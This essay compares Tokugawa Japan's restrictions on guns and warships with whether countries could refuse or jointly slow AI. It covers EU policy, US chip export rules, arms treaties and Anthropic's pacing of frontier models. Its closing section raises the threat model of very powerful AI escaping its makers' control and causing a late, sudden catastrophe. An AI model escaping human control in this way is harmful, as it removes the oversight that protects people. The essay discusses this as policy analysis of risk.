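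*Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a post by the blogger lupusyonderboy, mentions that the Meiji government found thousands of old matchlocks in storehouses, refitted them and used them against rebel samurai. This weakens the idea that Japan had got rid of its guns. Perrin's supporters can point to another story in the post, about John Rodgers, an American naval officer who visited Tanegashima in 1855 and thought the people there hardly knew what a gun was. But Rodgers was a passing visitor to one small island.

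### What is left of Perrin's case

Perrin was right that the shogunate restricted gun-making. In 1607 it made Nagahama, the district around Kunitomo, the only authorised centre for making guns. Smiths there could not move to other provinces, share their methods or sell a gun without reporting to the authorities. By about 1625 four master families and forty ordinary ones lived there, and the shogunate paid them a stipend even when they made nothing, so that they would not look for private customers. Dafoe is right about the stipend but wrong about its effects.

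The best-known production figures for Nagahama are 53 large matchlocks and 334 small ones, but writers disagree about what they measure. Galindo García gives them as the total output from 1625 to 1673, and lists another 34 large and 250 small guns for 1706 to 1714. lupusyonderboy, following Perrin, treats the first pair as a standing order for 53 large guns in one year and 334 small ones in the next.

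The figures probably describe a standing order rather than totals. Read that way, they come to about 190 guns a year in the first period and about 140 in the second. That is a believable workload for 44 families, and it fits Galindo García's use of the figures as evidence of a fall. If they were totals, Nagahama made only about eight guns a year at first and more than thirty a year later, a roughly fourfold rise. Only the original order books could settle the point.

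Guns were also made in Sakai, a port near Osaka, where output rose from about 290 a year in the 1620s to about 2,500 a year in the 1660s, after the shogunate had supposedly given Nagahama a monopoly. Sakai's output then collapsed, though Galindo García gives two figures for the years around 1700, about 500 and fewer than 50, without reconciling them. The number of gunsmiths in Sakai fell from 67 in 1695 to about 20 in 1715.

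Historians disagree about why production fell. Alexander Astroth, whom lupusyonderboy quotes at length, defends Perrin in part. He argues that the shogunate "deliberately put an end to" gun-making and innovation in the seventeenth century, and that this kept the lords from buying guns at home or abroad. Conrad Totman wrote in his review of Perrin's book that "Guns went out of style because war ended", and Peter Lorge likewise thinks the gunpowder revolution was "rendered irrelevant by peace".

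The wars had ended by 1615, half a century before Sakai's gun output peaked, so peace cannot be the only reason for the fall. The shogunate's rules of 1607 didn't stop production either. The most likely explanation is that villagers replaced armies as customers. In 1657 the shogunate limited village guns around Edo to hunting and farm work, and in 1661 it required hunters to have licences. Allowing guns for these purposes raised demand at first. Output then dropped sharply as officials tightened control, and again when the shogun Tsunayoshi extended the rules to the whole country in the 1680s.

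That timing supports Astroth's view that regulation caused much of the decline in gun-making, but not his claim that gun-making ceased. Part of the decline at Sakai and Kunitomo came from losing business to local smiths, who could supply villages without waiting for approval from Edo. Kunitomo's smiths got permission to take private orders only in 1731, and Sakai's only in 1746. Nobody seems to know how many guns the local smiths made.

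Peace probably explains why the lords put up with the rules. Sendai shows that a rich domain could evade them, but most lords had little reason to try because they didn't expect to fight.

Technical progress slowed more clearly than production did. Kunitomo's smiths made barrels lighter and added screws to their locks, but the basic weapon stayed the same. The Japanese had known since 1643 about the flintlock, which strikes a spark and needs no burning cord, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun Yoshimune in 1721, but flintlocks remained a curiosity. MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan* notes that the matchlock was Japan's dominant firearm for more than three centuries, while newer designs replaced it in the West. Farmers scaring off boars didn't need anything better, and lords on parade cared more about how their guns looked than how fast they fired.

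### What this does to the two arguments

Perrin wanted an example of unilateral refusal, in which one state does without a technology while its rivals keep using it. Japan is weak evidence for that. The shogunate kept guns in its arsenals, and the samurai kept practising with them. For two centuries, no foreign power tried to exploit Japan's outdated weapons. When one seemed likely to do so, the shogunate and several domains began to rearm, some of them before Perry arrived.

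The Japanese record is better evidence about whether rivals can be kept from arming against each other. The lords avoided an arms race for a long time, even though their forebears had adopted the gun as fast as anyone in the world. The controls on arms had gaps, as the Sendai gun works shows, but they apparently did not have to be perfect as long as no lord thought he could win a war.

lupusyonderboy sees a likeness here to nuclear disarmament, because Japan under the seclusion policy was nearly a closed system, as the whole Earth is. The likeness is real but limited. Ieyasu had beaten his rivals in battle, and his successors held their families hostage. Nobody stands above the nuclear powers in that way. The Tokugawa settlement was therefore some distance from collective restraint in the usual sense, an arrangement in which rivals all limit a technology so that none gains from another's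 abstention. One party imposed the limits and kept the strongest position for itself.

The understanding between lords and villagers comes closer, and it may be a better model than Perrin's for people worried about nuclear weapons, since both sides kept their guns and chose not to fire them. It depended on stable villages and on lords who cared about their reputations. By the early nineteenth century, more people had lost their land, and armed gangs had begun to extort money and food from villages. Howell found that from the 1840s rural people increasingly treated their guns as weapons again. The gangs had never been party to the understanding, so villagers could not rely on it for protection.

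Dafoe's mechanism of competition still fits the corrected history fairly well. Japanese lords adopted guns quickly while they were fighting each other, let them stagnate when the fighting stopped, and bought rifles as fast as they could when danger returned in the 1850s and 1860s. This history also widens his point a little, because it shows that a society can become vulnerable without rejecting a technology, if it stops improving it while others continue.

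But Japan's treatment of firearms was not the deliberate refusal that Dafoe was looking for. The shogunate wanted obedient lords and quiet villages, and Japan's guns became outdated largely as a side effect. Dafoe's claim that the technology was lost also makes Japan's recovery look more miraculous than it was, since the country still had gunsmiths, gunnery teachers and a large stock of old weapons to build on.

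Ships would support his argument better than guns. The shogunate did refuse large warships, banning them for more than two centuries, but Japan could maintain the ban only until a foreign fleet came.

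## Does the argument carry over from steamships to AI?

The shogunate could do without large ships as long as nobody sent a fleet. Whether a government could do without AI in the same way depends on what it would be giving up. It might decline to build the most capable, or "frontier", models, keep AI out of its economy or its armed forces, or only ban particular uses. Dafoe's argument applies where a rival gains from the refusal, and these choices differ a great deal in how much a rival would gain.

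### What a country might refuse

A country loses least by banning particular uses of AI. On 2 December 2026 the European Union began to apply a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, according to a European Commission announcement that month. This ban gives no advantage to foreign armies or exporters. New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on pupils' use of generative AI in September 2026, according to Education Week. New York's covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's covers all pupils. These bans could do some harm if AI turned out to be a very good teacher, but the harm would build up over years, and the districts could lift the bans long before it became serious.

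Most countries have never built a frontier model. Their firms rent American models or download Chinese ones, so a country that doesn't build its own gives its rivals little advantage as long as foreign models remain available. It does become dependent on the suppliers, which worries European governments.

Keeping AI out of the economy would be much more expensive if AI raises output as its makers expect, and it would also weaken the armed forces. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) class AI with steam and electricity as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, finds uses almost everywhere and needs other inventions and new ways of working before its benefits appear. They argue that such a technology has far more civilian uses than military ones, so most of the engineers, factories and money are in the civilian economy, and an army has to draw on them.

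Their main case is electricity. In 1904 the Russian military pioneered jamming enemy radio in combat. But Russia's electrical industry was too weak for its forces to take full advantage of the technology. The country did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per head until 1930. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began, and by the end its factories were making 30,000 a year.

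Refusing AI only in the armed forces gives a rival's army a direct advantage, so it looks like the most dangerous choice. But if Ding and Dafoe are right, it may be easier to reverse than a refusal across the whole economy, because a country whose firms use AI every day already has engineers who can help if its generals change their minds. A country with a few AI weapons but no AI industry is roughly where Russia was in 1904.

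### What governments did in 2026

European leaders met in Dublin on 13 November 2026 for their first in-depth discussion of AI. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), António Costa, the president of the European Council, called for Europe to adopt AI faster and reduce its critical dependencies. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said Europe was planning seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for around €30 billion. She thought Europe's wider technological independence would take at least €500 billion. According to trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), she wanted the money for computing power and top European models, among other things.

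The EU's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, was more urgent. In his blueprint of 30 November, described in EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026), he warned that Europe risked falling further behind without immediate action. He wanted Europe to have 15 per cent of the world's computing capacity by 2030 and included defence among his priority sectors. His deadline was 12 to 18 months, according to the headline of Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). In September a coalition including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager had already proposed the same 15 per cent and allowed Europe one year, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*.

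This is vicarious selection, since nobody has yet defeated Europe with AI. But the deadlines come from people arguing for investment, and the leaders have not acted as if they fully believed those deadlines. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the gigafactory plan was stalling on the day of the meeting. Europe also faces mostly economic competition, which is a weaker pressure than Perry's warships.

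Dafoe's conditions fit the United States and China better. They compete intensely in arms and trade, and AI clearly makes new military and economic arrangements possible. The size of the advantage to adopters is less certain, because the largest gains are still forecasts.

No government seems to have chosen to do without AI altogether. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in the spring of 2023. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Both measures were brief and applied only to particular products. The apparent lack of refusals fits Dafoe's rule, but it could also be because people want AI for its own sake, as they wanted telephones. Milner and Solstad's figures suggest that technology spreads quite quickly even when competition between states is weak.

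Some countries are not free to choose. Perry forced Japan to open, whereas the American government is now trying to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without having to import them.

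Foreigners were willing to sell Japan rifles and battleships, but a country that turns AI down now and regrets it later may find that nobody will sell it the chips. The chip rule also makes it harder to count the countries that have refused AI, because a country that cannot get it may look much the same from outside as one that does not want it.

### How long an abstainer might have

Japan fell behind over two centuries and recovered within a few decades. It had that long partly because the leaders were themselves moving slowly for most of the time. A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size, and the one that adopts a technology grows at a rate *g* each year while the one that abstains grows at a rate *h*. The adopter's economy becomes *k* times as large as the abstainer's after *t* years, where

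t = ln k / ln[(1 + g) / (1 + h)]

If the rates are 3 and 1 per cent, the adopter is three times as large after about 56 years. If they are 30 and 2 per cent, it takes about 4.5 years.

Recovery is also harder at the higher growth rate. If the abstainer gave in after those 4.5 years, copied everything it could and grew at 40 per cent while the leader continued at 30, it would need almost 15 more years to catch up. If it only matched the leader's growth, it would remain a third of the leader's size. These numbers are not forecasts. No large economy has ever sustained growth of 30 per cent, and economists disagree about whether AI could cause it.

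The history of electricity suggests that a country that refused AI would have more time. Ding and Dafoe point out that inventors had a practical dynamo by the 1870s, but American factories did not get the full benefit until the 1920s, after owners had rearranged them so that each machine had its own motor. Armed forces were also slow. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888 and the British fleet had wireless telegraphy in 1900, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy took about fifteen years to adopt radio fully because senior officers thought it threatened their authority on board.

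Even Bradley Fiske, the American officer who did much to electrify the navy, misjudged radio, writing in 1904 that it had "no military usefulness whatever". Submarines, which had few uses outside war, spread much faster. The US Navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets of them.

Slow change gives a country that abstains more time, but a country that starts late then has decades of adjustment ahead. Ding and Dafoe stress that laggards "do not inevitably catch up". AI may well spread faster than electricity did, because it requires less rebuilding and can write much of the software needed to use it. But officers who dislike taking orders from headquarters will presumably resist change as much as before.

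Getting a good model is the easy part, at least for now. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best of these trail the leading closed models by months. Getting a good model would become harder if the Chinese developers stopped publishing theirs.

The short gap gives some support to the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who suggested in 2018 that commercial AI might spread quickly and narrow the military differences between countries. Ding and Dafoe reply that having one dynamo did not make an army electrified. Downloading a model probably wouldn't be enough either. A government that had abstained from AI for ten years could have a model running within days, if it had the chips, but it would lack the engineers, data and working practices that make it useful.

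### Whether rivals could hold back together

So far this has been about a country refusing AI alone, but its position changes if its rivals abstain too. Dafoe discussed that possibility with 80,000 Hours, using a case where researchers have only "90%" solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what its operators intend, so nobody can trust the models beyond a certain scale. If people know this and can coordinate globally, he said, they can still use AI "within domains and to the extent that is safe and beneficial". He thought global coordination was almost necessary and sufficient for a good outcome. Without it, he could imagine things going badly even with perfectly aligned AI, because great powers would use it against each other.

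This is consistent with his view of Japan, since coordination would weaken the competition that drives the process. Two treaties on other dangerous technologies give some idea of how likely coordination is.

| | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 | Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Five members keep nuclear weapons and the others promise not to acquire them | No member may develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons |
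| Military advantage | Very large, mainly as a deterrent | Doubtful, because germs act slowly and can infect the attacker's own side |
| Verification | International inspectors check nuclear material in the states without weapons | No inspections, and talks on creating them collapsed in 2001 |
| Cheating | Iraq had a secret programme by the 1980s, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 | The Soviet Union kept up a huge secret programme for about two decades after signing |

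Nine states have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 there might be by the 1970s. American security guarantees to allies probably did as much to limit the spread as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the strongest states wrote the rules and kept the weapon, much as the shogunate did with its lords. South Africa, unusually, built its own bombs and then gave them up, but it dismantled them around 1990, when the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola and it no longer had much reason to keep them.

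The biological convention is more equal and much easier to break. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, when the United States already had a nuclear deterrent. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Still, the United States does not seem to have lost much by giving up the weapons, because they were of so little use.

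Cheating on an AI agreement would matter more. AI has obvious military value, like nuclear weapons, and so many peaceful uses, like biology, that a general ban is out of the question. The largest training runs would be hard to hide from inspectors because they need great numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. But it is much harder to tell from outside what a data centre is computing, and a finished model can be copied like any other file. An agreement to limit the largest training runs therefore looks easier to check than one on how armies use the resulting models.

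Some companies have tried to slow down without a treaty. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for this in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He accepts much of the competition argument, writing that not building AI may leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", but he thinks developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Nvidia's head had already disagreed, and neither the US nor the Chinese government joined in.

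On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is presumably so small because Anthropic's rivals keep working during the delay and its own smaller-scale research continues.

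The group wants a much longer pause, so a low figure helps its case, and nobody can check the figure. But even if the true delay were ten times as long, it would be about a month. The delay does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much so far. Its shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

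Rules for every company would do more, but perhaps not much more. Amodei proposes a law under which developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Amodei hoped that pacing development might gain an extra year or two. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of these waits using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delays are this short because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

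Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. But if China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing. Even a firm supporter of a pause would not want the United States to keep it up alone, as Dafoe's theory would predict.

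### If AI endangers its owner

The best reply to the competition argument is that the argument assumes AI helps whoever adopts it. If very powerful AI is likely to escape its makers' control, the country that builds it first suffers a disaster instead of gaining an advantage, and Dafoe's third condition fails. A government could then refuse such AI out of self-interest, whatever its rivals did. This reply applies only to systems likely to escape control, so it is no reason to keep AI out of hospitals or tractor factories. It is consistent with Dafoe's theory, which places the natural environment above military competition.

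Amodei accepts the principle. Lifland quotes him calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but adding that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

But rivals may not see the danger in time. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI developers to people driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Anthropic's offer amounts to slowing to 85. The comparison assumes that the canyon is there, which the developers dispute, but it explains how sensible people could drive over the edge. The benefits of AI come early and everyone can see them, while the worst danger may come late and with little warning. Officials in Edo could study China's defeat before they faced a Western fleet. With AI, the first clear demonstration of the danger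 might be a catastrophe that also hits the countries that abstained.

A visible danger might not be enough either. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and the weapons programme continued for another decade.
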